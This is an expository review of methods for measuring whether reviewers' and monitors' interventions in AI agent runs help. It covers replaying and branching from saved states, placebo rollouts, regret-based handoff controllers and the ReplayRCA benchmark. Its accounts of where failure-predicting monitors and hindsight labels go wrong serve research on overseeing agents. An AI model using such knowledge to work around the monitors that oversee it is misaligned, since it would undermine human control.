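A small randomised experiment can supply the random assignment that a large log lacks. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) combines both with replayed outputs to compare language models when users choose which one to use. Someone who likes short summaries may pick a model known for them and also rate its summaries more highly. Suppose such readers give a particular summary 0.9 and everyone else gives it 0.5. If the population is evenly split, the summary's true average is 0.7, but if 80% of the people who chose that model prefer short summaries, its average in the log is 0.82.

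Their method separates what a model would write from how people would rate it. To find out what each model would write, the researchers run it again on stored inputs. To learn how people rate an output, they use the experiment, which assigns models at random. If x is the input, a the model and m its output, the expected score of model a on that input is:

q(x, a) = E[ r*(x, m) ], with m drawn from replays of model a on input x

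Here r*(x, m) is the average score in the experiment for output m on input x. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that replays and the experiment together determine this value, assuming, among other things, that the replay is accurate and the experiment covers the kinds of output being scored. The log isn't needed for a valid comparison, and even a large log can only make the estimate more precise.

Whether pooling the log with an experiment works better than using the experiment alone depends on the size of the experiment. Jin and Syrgkanis tested six estimation methods on summaries of 48 news articles by 20 systems. No human reviewers took part. A language model scored the summaries, and the researchers resampled those scores for four invented types of user to generate both the log and the experiment. They measured each method's loss as the drop in score from recommending the wrong system. With 20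 experimental ratings and 2,000 log entries, the loss was 0.0170 using the experiment alone and 0.0128 using a method that pools it with the log. With 200 experimental ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128.

The pooling method had the best average rank over 48 settings. Using the log alone came second, so confounding did limited damage in this benchmark, but that reflects how the researchers built the log and may not hold elsewhere. Doubly robust correction sometimes increased error. With 100 experimental ratings, it raised the error in the experiment-only method's estimates of the systems' average scores from 0.109 to 0.250. There were only about five ratings for each of the 20 systems, so the noise the correction added outweighed the bias it removed.

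A second benchmark used real coding agents' patches for software bugs. The score combined whether the patch fixed the bug with features such as its size and how closely it stuck to the issue. When the score depended mostly on those features, a method that used the log to learn about them did well. Once fixing the bug had more than about a quarter of the maximum weight, methods that learned from the log's recorded scores did better. A company with plenty of data on how tidy its agents' patches are can't assume the data will help predict which ones work. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend confirming any choice with a live randomised trial.

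Their proof also requires that the user's unrecorded traits don't affect the output once the input and the model are fixed. This condition is reasonable when a model returns one answer to one request, but it fails in a long agent run, as Jin and Syrgkanis acknowledge, because the user keeps responding. Suppose two developers give the same agent the same bug. One notices and corrects a wrong assumption the agent makes at the third step, and the other doesn't. The final patches differ because of what each developer knows, and a replay from the original request can't recreate corrections that depend on that knowledge.

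Randomly assigning the agent wouldn't solve this. More knowledgeable developers would tend to get better patches and might also judge patches more strictly, so a given patch's score would still partly reflect who helped produce it. An analyst could restore the assumption by treating only the agent's next action as the output and everything the developer had typed so far as part of the input. The scores would then have to measure the value of that single action, but most review logs record, at best, how the whole run turned out.

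## Running both options from the same saved state

If researchers can save and restore the state of an agent's run, they can return to a decision point and execute the option the reviewer didn't choose. Executing two or more options from the same saved state is called *branching*. It produces the outcome of the unchosen option directly, so researchers don't have to estimate it from other runs.

### How branching works

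Suppose an agent proposes a database write as its eighth action, and a reviewer replaces it with a different write. To find out whether the replacement helped, a researcher would:

1. Record the run, including every action and its result.
2. Choose the decision points to study (here, the eighth action).
3. Restore the database and the agent to their state just before that action.
4. Check that the restored state matches the original.
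5. Execute the agent's write in one copy and the reviewer's replacement in another.
6. Let the agent continue in each copy until the run ends.
7. Score both final outcomes by the same standard and subtract.

Each continuation from the restored state to the end is a *rollout*. Over n decision points, the estimated average effect of intervening is:

(1/n) Σᵢ [ Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) ]

In the log of database writes, most of the troubled histories were in the group with interventions. With branching, every history appears once in each group, so both groups contain the same mix. The groups match even on features nobody recorded, such as task difficulty, because both copies start from the same task in the same state. The researcher doesn't need to know why the reviewer stepped in or how likely that was. Branching also solves the overlap problem, because even if reviewers stop every deletion, a researcher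 can let one go ahead in a copy.

A single pair of rollouts is weak evidence, because language models choose their words partly at random and the same agent may succeed once and fail once from the same state. Researchers can reduce this variation by making the model always pick the most likely next word, but *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) notes that the output can still vary.

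Their experiment shows why it can be worth continuing a run to see a step's consequences instead of judging the step by its appearance. They deleted one document at a time from what a search agent had read and reran the rest of the search. One question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A passage naming Linda Lingle as governor didn't mention a party, but it gave the agent the name it needed for its next search. Over 23,322 such tests, a document's usefulness on its own was almost unrelated to its effect on the run (rank correlation −0.026). Random variation between reruns would weaken that correlation, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger.

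The effect of an intervention can also change within one run. *When to Forget* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) branched a course-planning agent's run at several points and changed only what the agent remembered of six failed attempts. At step 15, the agent succeeded in all five repetitions with the full record and in none with a summary. At step 27, it recovered equally fast with either, and the same summary saved 1,908 tokens (the units of text that a model processes). This is a single case with no human reviewer, but it illustrates why a branching result applies to a particular history and not to a type of intervention.

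### What has to be restored

Anything that could influence the rest of the run must be the same in every copy. This includes the environment (files, databases and installed software), the agent's context (the text it has seen so far), any notes it keeps between runs, and the outside services it calls.

One approach, used by the training method in *SPROUT* (2026), is to save a coding agent's whole file system after each turn, along with the agent's context at that moment. If the two came from different moments, the context might include an edit that the restored files lacked. SPROUT also forbids background processes, so everything that persists between turns is on disk. Each branch writes its changes to a separate layer, which keeps the branches from affecting each other.

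Some checkpoints omit part of the agent's state. Those in *RippleCP* (2026) hold a coding agent's files and conversation but not its running processes or open tool sessions. If a test server was running at the decision point but not after the restore, a rollout could fail for that reason alone, and an analyst might blame the reviewer's decision.

The other approach is to start the task over and have software repeat the logged actions up to the decision point, so the model doesn't choose them again. This works well when the same action always has the same result, as in many test environments, but poorly when the agent reads live web pages.

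Researchers have to restore the notes that the agent keeps between runs as well as its files. If the agent wrote "the customer has two accounts" after the original run, and a researcher restores only the files, both rollouts will start with information that the agent didn't have at the time. The model has to stay the same too. If a company compares old logged interventions with reruns by a newer model, the estimated effect will include any difference between the models.

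Outside services are the hardest part to reproduce. A researcher can play back the answers a service gave in the original run, but after the branch the agent may ask something new. If the log contains only the stock level for red shoes and the agent in one branch asks about blue ones, the researcher has no recorded answer to return.

### Checking the replay

A small mistake in the restored state can bias every comparison that follows, so researchers test the replay before trying any alternatives. The protocol in *ReplayRCA* (2026) repeats every recorded action and requires each result to match the original byte for byte. It also includes a placebo rollout, which repeats the agent's own action after the restore to check whether restoring a run changes its outcome. Chen and colleagues compare the tools used, their arguments and results, and a *hash* of the state (a short code that changes if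 any part of the state changes).

A replay can pass one check and still be wrong. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) branched simulated robot runs and replayed 3,000 checkpoints, all of which reproduced the recorded movements exactly. But a stricter test with the random disturbances switched off showed that the robot's observations in the branches didn't match those in the original run on tasks with simulated sensor noise. The researchers corrected the software and reran the affected branches.

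Discarding replays that fail a check is sensible, but it biases the sample toward runs that are easier to replay. Suppose 90% of runs in a fixed test database replay correctly, compared with 20% of runs that use live websites. The remaining branches will mostly come from database work, so a manager shouldn't assume that the result applies to browsing. Researchers should report how many replays they discarded and what kinds of runs these came from.

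### Testing a log for selection bias

Branching can measure the bias in an existing log. In the database log, 58% of the 200 writes with an intervention succeeded, compared with 87% of the other 800.

A researcher could restore each of the 200 runs to the moment before the intervention and let the agent's original write proceed. On average, 42% of these rollouts would succeed. The effect on the writes that got an intervention is therefore +16 points (58 − 42). The selection term, which the researcher could not have calculated from the log alone, is −45 points (42 − 87). With 200 rollouts, chance could move the 42% by about 7 points in either direction, which is far too little to explain a 45-point difference.

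Rerunning the 200 writes where a reviewer intervened needs no reviewer, because this time the agent is left alone. For the other 800 writes, someone has to supply the interventions. If those interventions were as good as the originals, 88% of the 800 runs would succeed instead of 87%. Weighting the 16-point gain in the first group and the 1-point gain in the second by group size gives an average effect of +4 points over all 1,000 writes (0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1).

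The reruns can also show whether a statistical adjustment is good enough. If "clean" and "troubled" capture every confounder, writes with the same history should succeed equally often when left alone, whether or not the reviewer originally intervened. In this example, 30% of the 40 troubled writes that reviewers left alone succeeded, and 30% of the 160 that got an intervention would succeed when rerun without it.

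The result is different for the supervisor who had read the customers' emails. If the 160 troubled writes she stopped were rerun and allowed to proceed, 25% would succeed, compared with 50% of the 40 she allowed. That 25-point difference reveals a hidden confounder, even though the emails don't appear in the log. In the log, her interventions on troubled writes seemed to lower the success rate by 5 points (45 − 50), but the reruns show that they raised it by 20 (45 − 25).

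A company doesn't need to rerun every case, because a random sample of the interventions is enough for an estimate.

### Failure risk and the value of intervening

Many monitors estimate how likely a run is to fail and call for help when the risk passes a threshold. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) used branching to test whether this is a good way to decide when to call for help in *Calibration Is Not Control*. The agents ran on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Depending on the test, the help came from a scripted expert, a stronger model or the agent's own model checking its answer, but never from a person.

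Two runs can have the same 82% risk of failure when an expert could rescue one of them and nobody could rescue the other. Asking for help makes sense only in the first run, while in the second it would be better to quit. Zhang and colleagues therefore define the *intervention value* as the expected utility of intervening, and compare it with the expected utility of continuing:

Q_a(h) = E[ U_a | history = h ]

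τ(h) = Q_intervene(h) − Q_continue(h)

Here U_a is the utility of the rest of the run after choosing option a, and τ(h) is the intervention effect with costs included. If the only options are to continue or intervene, the sign of τ(h) determines which to choose. The failure risk depends only on what happens if the agent continues, so it doesn't directly indicate whether intervening would help.

Most of the experiments used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. At each decision point, Zhang and colleagues compared continuing, handing the task to the simulation's built-in expert planner, and quitting. Success scored 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, minus 0.01 for each step and 0.05 for the handoff. They replayed each run to the decision point and kept only replays that matched the original at every step.

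To score a controller (the program that chooses between the options), they used *regret*, the average amount of utility lost by not choosing the best option:

regret = average over decision points of [ utility of the best option − utility of the chosen option ]

For example, if continuing would fail after 5 more steps, its utility is −1.05. If the expert would succeed in 6 steps, handing off has a utility of 0.89 (1 − 0.05 − 0.06). A controller that continues has a regret of 1.94, one that quits has a regret of 0.89, and one that hands off has none. Each option ran only once, so the "best" option sometimes came out ahead by chance. This inflates every controller's regret, but the inflation cancels out when comparing controllers on the same branches.

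The central experiment changed only what the controller learned to predict. Every version used the same 26 input features, statistical model and method for turning a prediction into a choice, except that the version predicting both utilities needed its own rule for combining them.

| What the controller learned to predict | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Whether continuing would fail | 0.513 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 |
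| Advantage of handing off over continuing | 0.152 |
| Whether the handoff would succeed | 0.124 |
| Utility of handing off | 0.094 |
| Utilities of continuing and handing off | 0.069 |

Predicting the utility of handing off, rather than predicting failure, cut regret from 0.513 to 0.094, a reduction of 0.419 (95% interval 0.340 to 0.501). Predicting the advantage of handing off over continuing, τ(h), worked less well, probably because quitting was also an option. If handing off has an expected utility of −0.5 and continuing has −1, handing off has an advantage of 0.5, but quitting is still better than both.

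At points where the failure score was above 0.7, handing off was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. The two kinds of case were mixed together throughout the range, so no threshold could separate them. Making the scores more accurate as probabilities didn't help either. One standard correction cut the calibration error of the agent's own confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318 because the correction rescales the scores without changing their order. A threshold on the new scale therefore picks out the same cases as some threshold on the old one.

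The researchers then tested trained controllers on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, with GPT-5.4 replacing the scripted expert. The controller trained on branching results handed off in 35% of tasks, and the agent or GPT-5.4 succeeded in 45% of all tasks. A controller based on failure risk handed off in 48% of tasks, and the success rate was 37%. Handing off every task gave a 40% success rate, so handing off more often did not always raise the success rate.

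This test supports the method, but the practical gain was modest. The better controller's average utility was 0.020, compared with −0.010 for quitting every task at the first decision. Zhang and colleagues don't give a confidence interval for that difference. They also can't say how much of the improvement over the failure-based controller came from better handoffs and how much from better decisions to quit.

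The size of the benefit depended heavily on the kind of help. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of science tasks, the expert took three correct steps and then returned control to the agent, which is closer to how a person might correct an agent. The controller trained on branching results had a regret of 0.169 there, compared with 0.245 for the failure-based one. When the help was the same model checking its own answer, the gains were smaller still, at 0.029 on school mathematics problems and 0.019 on questions that draw on several documents. The interval for the document questions included zero.

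To test whether weak help was the cause, the researchers replaced the self-check with an imaginary one that was always right. The gain rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on the mathematics problems, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on the document questions. Weak help may therefore have limited the gain in mathematics, although the change also affected what the controllers learned. In another ALFWorld test, the expert took only two or three steps before the task ended. Controllers trained on the handoff's outcome alone did no better than the failure-based one, and only the controller that predicted both utilities improved on it.

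### Accurate alarms that don't prevent failure

An accurate alarm can reduce an agent's success rate. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when agents would fail. Given a random failing case and a random successful one, it ranked the failing case as riskier about 94% of the time. When it raised an alarm, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. On a set of 100 questions, even the least harmful version of this intervention cut the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38.5%. Another agent, GLM-4.7, was unaffected by the best version and lost a few points with the others.

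They explain these results by counting two kinds of change. An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed or disrupt one that would have succeeded. If p is the failure rate without intervention, r is the share of failures rescued and d is the share of successes disrupted, then:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervening therefore helps only if p > d / (r + d). In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time (p), and the interventions rescued about 12% of failures (r) and disrupted about 56% of successes (d). The failure rate was above the threshold of 82%, so the formula predicted a benefit. In the full test of 202 tasks, one kind of intervention raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. With the same r and d, intervening would lower the success rate of an agent that failed only half the time by 22 percentage points.

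The timing of the alarms made little difference. On the question set, the Qwen-3-8B agent succeeded 57% of the time without interventions, 51% with the alarm and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random times. Most of the harm therefore seems to have come from interrupting the agent at all. Even a human reviewer who spots every bad action could lower the agent's success rate if it reacts badly to being stopped.

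Vasudev and colleagues compared whole runs with and without the alarm, not branches from a shared state. Some outcomes would have differed between two runs of the same agent even without the alarm, so their counts of rescues and disruptions are probably both too high. This doesn't bias the overall change in success.

The robot study did branch from shared states, and it also found that good predictions were not enough to make intervening worthwhile. Its monitors passed 61 of 75 checks on how well and how early they detected failure. But none of 15 comparisons showed a clearly lower cost from stopping and restarting the robot after an alarm than from never intervening. Under the study's assumptions, stopping a failing attempt immediately saved about 0.23 times the cost of a restart, while a false alarm added about 1.24 times that cost. One monitor raised false alarms in 7.25% of successful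 attempts, but needed a rate of 1.01% or lower to break even.

The kind of intervention mattered in that study too. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 included a point from which the robot had a good chance of recovering by itself. Adding a scripted recovery manoeuvre as a second option raised the number to 34, but in some other conditions the same manoeuvre made recovery less likely. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran everything in simulation and chose the costs themselves, so their break-even rates don't transfer to other settings.

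If an alarm triggers a retry, the comparison must also account for the extra attempt. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on every task. Giving it a second attempt after each failure raises its success rate to 75%, even if failures can't be predicted. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts.

### Actions that can't be undone

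*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, points out that payments, messages and deletions often cannot be literally undone. Rebuilding a state by repeating recorded actions can also duplicate their effects, for example by charging a customer twice. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any way to roll back.

Researchers can run both options without making real payments or deletions by connecting the agent to test versions of the outside services. The result then depends on how realistic those services are. A test payment system can show that the agent entered the wrong amount, but not whether the customer would have noticed and complained. Payments and deletions are among the actions that companies have most reason to send to a human reviewer, so running both options may be least reliable for the reviews that matter most.

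When a task can't be run again, a model can predict what would have happened. *CausalFlow* (2026) does this for web-browsing tasks but executes alternative answers to programming and mathematics problems. Analysts should keep the two kinds of result separate because a predicted outcome is another judgment, and it may be wrong for the same reason as the reviewer's judgment. For instance, a harmful plan may have looked sensible to both the model and the reviewer.

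### People later in the run

After a branch, someone may still need to answer the agent's questions or review its next actions. Suppose a reviewer corrected the eighth action and two later actions in the original run. If nobody makes the later corrections in the rollouts, branching measures the value of the first correction in a run without further review.

Replaying the original user's messages doesn't solve this. If the user wrote "now run the tests" after the agent's tenth action, that message would make no sense in a branch where the agent hasn't written any code. *SWE-Together* (2026) replaces the user of a recorded coding session with a language model. The model is given the original user's goals, and after each turn it either sends a message or lets the agent continue.

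A simulated user can respond to new situations, but may not respond as the real person would have. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), the original user had asked for an extra hint in a program's output because a code review suggested one. In one replay, the new agent's review didn't suggest a hint, and the simulated user never asked for one. In another replay with the same agent, the review did suggest a hint, and the simulated user asked for it. Asking for the hint only when a review suggests it is a reasonable rule, but a real user might have thought of the hint without prompting, or stopped caring about it.

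### Choosing where to branch

Branching removes confounding at each decision point, but it doesn't make the chosen points representative. A researcher would have to branch at a random sample of all the database writes to find the average effect of +4 points. Branching only where reviewers intervened would give +16 points.

Published experiments often choose points in ways that favor particular results. The recovery experiment in *AgentRewind* (2026) starts only from runs that have already failed repeatedly, so it can't show what rewinding would do to a run that was going well. Chen and colleagues included only runs that had succeeded despite at least two earlier failures. Zhang and colleagues tried two sets of points in ALFWorld. Switching the training label from failure to the utility of handing off reduced regret by 0.419 in the main set and by 0.196 in a set of six evenly spaced points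 per run. The tasks and the amount of data also differed, but the size of the gain clearly depends on more than the method.

Running an alternative at every step takes a lot of compute, so researchers may be tempted to test only some steps. If a researcher tries one alternative at every step of a 50-step run and lets each rollout continue to step 50, the rollouts add 1,275 steps, about 25 times the original run. Saving and restoring the state usually adds less overhead. In RippleCP, saving took about 4 seconds on average and restoring took about 10. Rebuilding a state by repeating earlier actions can take much longer, and Zhang and colleagues needed 4 to 17 hours for each of the eight parts of their experiment with evenly spaced points.

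They also found that a quarter of the additional branches, chosen where the controller's predictions were most uncertain, gave 92% of the improvement from using all of them. This is an efficient way to train a controller, but the uncertain cases aren't a random sample, so their average effect would be a poor estimate of the average effect across all decision points. A company that also wants a good estimate could add a smaller random sample and calculate the estimate from that sample alone.

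### Branching from human decisions

No published study appears to have restored runs to the moments when human reviewers approved or rejected an agent's actions and then carried out both options. *SWE-WhatIf* comes close, since in one of its recorded sessions a user rejected an edit and told the agent to create a separate branch of the code first. But it replays the session with a different agent and a simulated user, so it can't show what the original agent's rejected edit would have led to.

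Researchers who train monitors on real logs have had to work without these outcomes. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that can allow an action, send the agent back with feedback, or pause for a human. Its training labels are based on how each run turned out, and the paper acknowledges that these labels are hindsight judgments, not measured differences between the options.

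A company with saved states could start with rejected actions, because it can run each one in an isolated copy without more work from the reviewer. This would show which rejections prevented a failure, which made no difference and which stopped an agent that was about to succeed. Approved actions would be harder to study, since a person would have to decide what to do instead. That person should see only what the original reviewer saw, because someone who knows how the run ended could write a much better correction than the reviewer could have.

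## Repeated rollouts and the placebo comparison

An agent that fails a run can succeed when rerun from the same state, even without a correction. Suppose a company restores 400 failed runs to the decision points where a reviewer thinks the agent went wrong, makes the reviewer's correction in each one and lets the agent finish. If 200 runs now succeed, the company can't assume the corrections caused all 200 successes.

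### Failing once and succeeding the next time

Runs can differ even when developers switch off the randomness in a model's choice of words. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) lists several causes on the provider's side: storing the model's numbers at lower precision, processing requests in batches, and spreading them across machines. A small difference early in a run can change what the agent reads next, and therefore the rest of the run.

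Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, used the least random setting. They took 54 successful runs by teams of web-browsing agents and ran each task three more times from the start, and 85 of the 162 new runs failed. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, had five agents attempt 50 professional tasks five times each. Depending on the agent, repeated attempts at the same task fell into different score bands (pass, partial or fail) for 18% to 46% of the tasks. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) counts 515 model-task pairs in which the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others.

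A set of recorded failures therefore mixes tasks that the agent can hardly ever do with tasks that it usually gets right. In this hypothetical example, an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and then simply attempts them all again:

| Tasks | Chance of success | Failed first time | Of these, succeed on rerun | Succeeded first time | Of these, succeed on rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy | 90% | 50 | 45 | 450 | 405 |
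| 500 hard | 30% | 350 | 105 | 150 | 45 |
| All 1,000 | 60% | 400 | 150 (37.5%) | 600 | 450 (75%) |

Nobody corrected anything, yet 37.5% of the failed tasks succeeded the second time. A quarter of the successes turned into failures, so the total stayed at 600. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Runs picked for a bad result do better next time on average, because bad luck helped put them in the group. If p is a task's chance of success, then:

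P(success on rerun | failed) = E[ p(1 − p) ] / E[ 1 − p ]

The success rate without a correction is zero only if every failed task had no chance of succeeding. If the company's 400 failed runs have the same mix of success chances from their restored states, 150 would have succeeded without a correction. The corrections would then have added 50 successes, a gain of 12.5 percentage points instead of 50.

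Sediqin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they reran tasks. Among tasks with unstable results, recorded passes scored lower on average in the reruns and recorded failures scored higher, while the average over all tasks hardly changed. They caution that the first two results follow largely from the definitions, since an unstable pass must have at least one lower-scoring repeat and an unstable failure at least one higher-scoring repeat.

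This problem arises when researchers select runs by how they ended, as studies of agent failure usually do. Selecting runs because a reviewer stepped in doesn't create the problem by itself, since the reviewer acted before anyone knew the outcome.

### Repeating the agent's own action

A placebo rollout repeats the agent's original action from the restored state, so it measures how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Let t be the decision point, aₜ the agent's own action, a′ the correction, k the number of rollouts for each, and Y the outcome of a rollout (1 or 0). The estimated effect of the correction is:

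(1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

The first average estimates the chance of success if the reviewer intervenes at this history, and the second estimates it if the agent's action goes ahead. Their difference estimates the intervention effect. The logged outcome can't replace the second average, because the researcher chose the run knowing that it had failed. Both sets of rollouts go through the restart, so any effect it has cancels out.

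The placebo must also start from the same decision point as the correction. *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark by Jeremy Canale and Fabien Soulis (preprint, October 2026), includes a 44-step run that failed because of a missing or incomplete email to a customer. Nine models replaced the email at step 43. Seven of the replacements succeeded in 5 of 5 rollouts and two in 4 of 5, compared with 1 of 5 for the agent's own email, so the gains were 80 and 60 percentage points. Another model changed the refund at step 42 and succeeded in 0 of 5 rollouts. The placebo at that step, repeating the agent's own refund, succeeded in 3 of 5, perhaps because the agent then wrote the email afresh. The estimated effect of changing the refund is therefore −60 percentage points, though without the placebo the change would appear to have no effect.

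*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a different comparison. The agent chooses the step again, and the researcher measures how the outcomes shift. This shows whether the original action was worse than the agent's usual choice at that point. A reviewer deciding whether to allow a proposed action needs the placebo comparison, because the agent will take that exact action if the reviewer doesn't intervene.

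### How many rollouts are enough

With one rollout per option, a correction that does nothing can easily look important. If the agent succeeds half the time either way, the correction will appear to rescue a quarter of runs and ruin another quarter. With k rollouts per option and success rates p₁ and p₀, the standard error of the estimated effect at one decision point is:

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/k + p₀(1 − p₀)/k )

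At 50% success and k = 5, the standard error of the difference between the two options is √(0.05 + 0.05) = 0.32, or 32 percentage points. A 95% interval would be about ±62 points, so five rollouts per option are too few to tell whether a particular correction helped. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes 200 rollouts per option, or 400 in total for a single decision point.

Averages are much easier to estimate. Over 62 decision points with five rollouts per option, the standard error falls to 32 / √62, or about 4 points. That figure covers only the randomness of the rollouts. To generalise to other decision points, a researcher also has to allow for how much the true effect varies between them. If that variation has a standard deviation of σ, then over n decision points with the same success rate p:

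standard error = √( (σ² + 2p(1 − p)/k) / n )

Suppose σ is 40 points and the company can run 620 rollouts. Running five per option at 62 decision points gives a standard error of 6.5 points, while running one per option at 310 decision points gives 4.6. Spreading the rollouts over many decision points is therefore better for estimating the average effect of review, but judging a single reviewer decision takes hundreds of rollouts from the same state.

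In the *ReplayRCA* data, using four rollouts per option instead of five changed a model's score by only 0.8 points on average. But reliably distinguishing two leading models would take about 84 failed runs if their true scores differ by 10 points, and about 337 if they differ by 5.

Trying several corrections and keeping the best one makes the result depend on luck again. Suppose a researcher tests ten useless corrections, each with a 50% success rate, in five rollouts each. There is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds at least four times. *Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) deals with this by choosing a correction with one set of rollouts and scoring it with another.

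### Correcting failures after the event

*ReplayRCA* applies the placebo comparison to a simulated back office for an online retailer. Agents compensate customers for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. The tasks contain traps such as an outdated policy or two customers with the same name. A program checks the final state exactly, down to the cent for refunds, so no model has to judge the result. The same action always has the same effect, so an earlier state can be restored exactly.

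Canale and Soulis gave 13 models the complete record of each of 62 failed runs and told them that the run had failed, but not why. Each model named one step and one replacement action. The original agent then continued by itself, in five rollouts with the correction and five with the placebo. The software stripped or shortened free text in the correction so that a model couldn't write instructions to the agent.

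As a baseline, the researchers picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action. The agent then succeeded in 27.7% of rollouts, so an evaluation without a placebo would have credited nearly 28 points to a reviewer who changed nothing. Subtracting the placebo success rate left an effect of −0.6 points. The effect should be zero apart from noise, because both sets of rollouts repeat the same action. The published interval, −2 to 0, is narrower than two independent sets should give, so the sets probably overlapped. If so, the −0.6 is weak evidence that the subtraction works, and the argument for using it depends on the study's design.

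The highest-scoring model, xAI's Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and the lowest-scoring one raised it by 32.3 points. Comparing every pair of the 13 models takes 78 tests, about four of which would look significant by chance at the usual threshold. After the researchers corrected for this, none of the 78 differences was significant. The experiment shows that models can often repair these failures with a single action, but not which model does it best.

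Subtracting the placebo success rate still changed the ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked fourth by raw success but ninth by net effect, because it chose steps from which the agent would more often have recovered without help. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from twelfth to seventh. When models chose a step in the first quarter of a run, the placebo succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 2% in the third quarter. An early correction leaves the agent more of the work to redo, which gives it more chances to succeed without help.

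### Supervising without knowing the ending

In the benchmark's live track, five models supervised 87 recorded runs, of which 62 were the same failures and 25 had succeeded. No human reviewers took part. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor saw the run so far and either let the action proceed or replaced it. It didn't know how the run would end and could intervene only once. The benchmark deducted 5 points for each intervention, whether or not it helped.

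The supervisor GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, raised the success rate by 30.6 points on the failing runs and did not change it on the successful ones, for an average gain of 21.8 points over all 87 runs. It intervened in 65 runs, which lowered that average by 3.7 points and left a net score of 18.1. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest net score, at 29.1.

Four of the supervisors had also diagnosed the same 62 failures after the event. The table leaves out the charge for intervening.

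| Model | Effect after the event | Effect live | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 (−23 to −5) |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 (−14 to +6) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 (−10 to +7) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 (−8 to +14) |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's gap is clearly larger than chance would produce. The model intervened in all 62 failing runs, so it didn't overlook them, but its interventions were less effective. The restriction to irreversible actions doesn't explain much either, because a live supervisor could also have acted at 90% of the steps the model chose in hindsight.

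Its live interventions did differ in timing and kind. In 40% of the runs, it intervened earlier than the point it named in hindsight. In 81%, it made the agent read something instead of redoing the pending action, compared with 41–48% for the other supervisors. After such an early hint, the agent still has to make the later decision and can repeat its mistake.

### Labels made with hindsight

Someone who labels a failed run afterwards knows that it failed and what the agent did next. A live reviewer knows neither, so those labels can mislead a monitor that has to act on the history alone.

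Suppose 100 runs reach a decision point with the same history, and 20 later fail. A person reading the finished runs might label the 20 failures "should have intervened" and the other 80 "fine", but nobody could tell the two groups apart at the decision point. If intervening would rescue half of the failures but spoil a fifth of the successes, intervening in all 100 runs would save 10 and ruin 16. The right label for all 100, including the 20 that failed, is therefore "let it proceed".

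Repeated rollouts avoid this problem because they average over the ways a run can continue from its history. A company could have people propose corrections after seeing only the history, then use rollouts to decide which corrections to label positive.

The same caution applies to choosing supervisors. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the stronger models at reviewing finished runs but had the lowest live score of the five. This makes testing reviewers on finished runs a doubtful substitute for testing them live. However, one model's gap doesn't show that hindsight generally raises reviewers' scores, and people may differ from models.

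Agreement between labels that only mark where a run went wrong is also weak evidence that correcting the marked step would repair the run. Canale and Soulis compared each model's choice of step with the other models' most common choice. GPT-6 Astra matched it most often, on 87% of the failures, but came eighth in repairs. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreeing with the others and repairing the run was only 0.43. Two people can also choose different steps and both be right. For example, if an agent skips the refund policy early and issues the wrong refund later, a correction at either point might repair the run.

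### Which runs the benchmark kept

The 62 failures were selected for being repeatable, so they are not typical. The agents made 792 first attempts, of which 124 ended in failures that the researchers considered suitable for retesting. The researchers kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task, which left 78. They then repeated the agent's own action five times at the first irreversible step and dropped any failure that turned into a success more than once, which left 62. Successful runs had to succeed in at least four of five such replays.

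With a placebo comparison, unstable runs would make the estimate noisier but wouldn't bias it. Leaving them out probably makes the published scores higher than the average effect over all 124 failures, because these are the runs where correction has the least to add. If an agent would succeed 60% of the time from some state without correction, no correction there can raise its success rate by more than 40 percentage points.

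The same filter may hide harm caused by interventions. Interventions on the successful runs changed the success rate by between 0 and 0.8 points on average, but those runs nearly always succeeded when replayed. An agent that is barely on course may react worse to an interruption, as the agents did in the study by Vasudev and colleagues.

The filter is also less strict than it appears. If the agent would succeed in 30% of replays of a failed run, that run still has a 53% chance of showing at most one success in five replays and staying in the sample. This may be one reason the random-step replays succeeded so often. Another is that a random step can fall before the first irreversible action, so the agent can redo more of the run.

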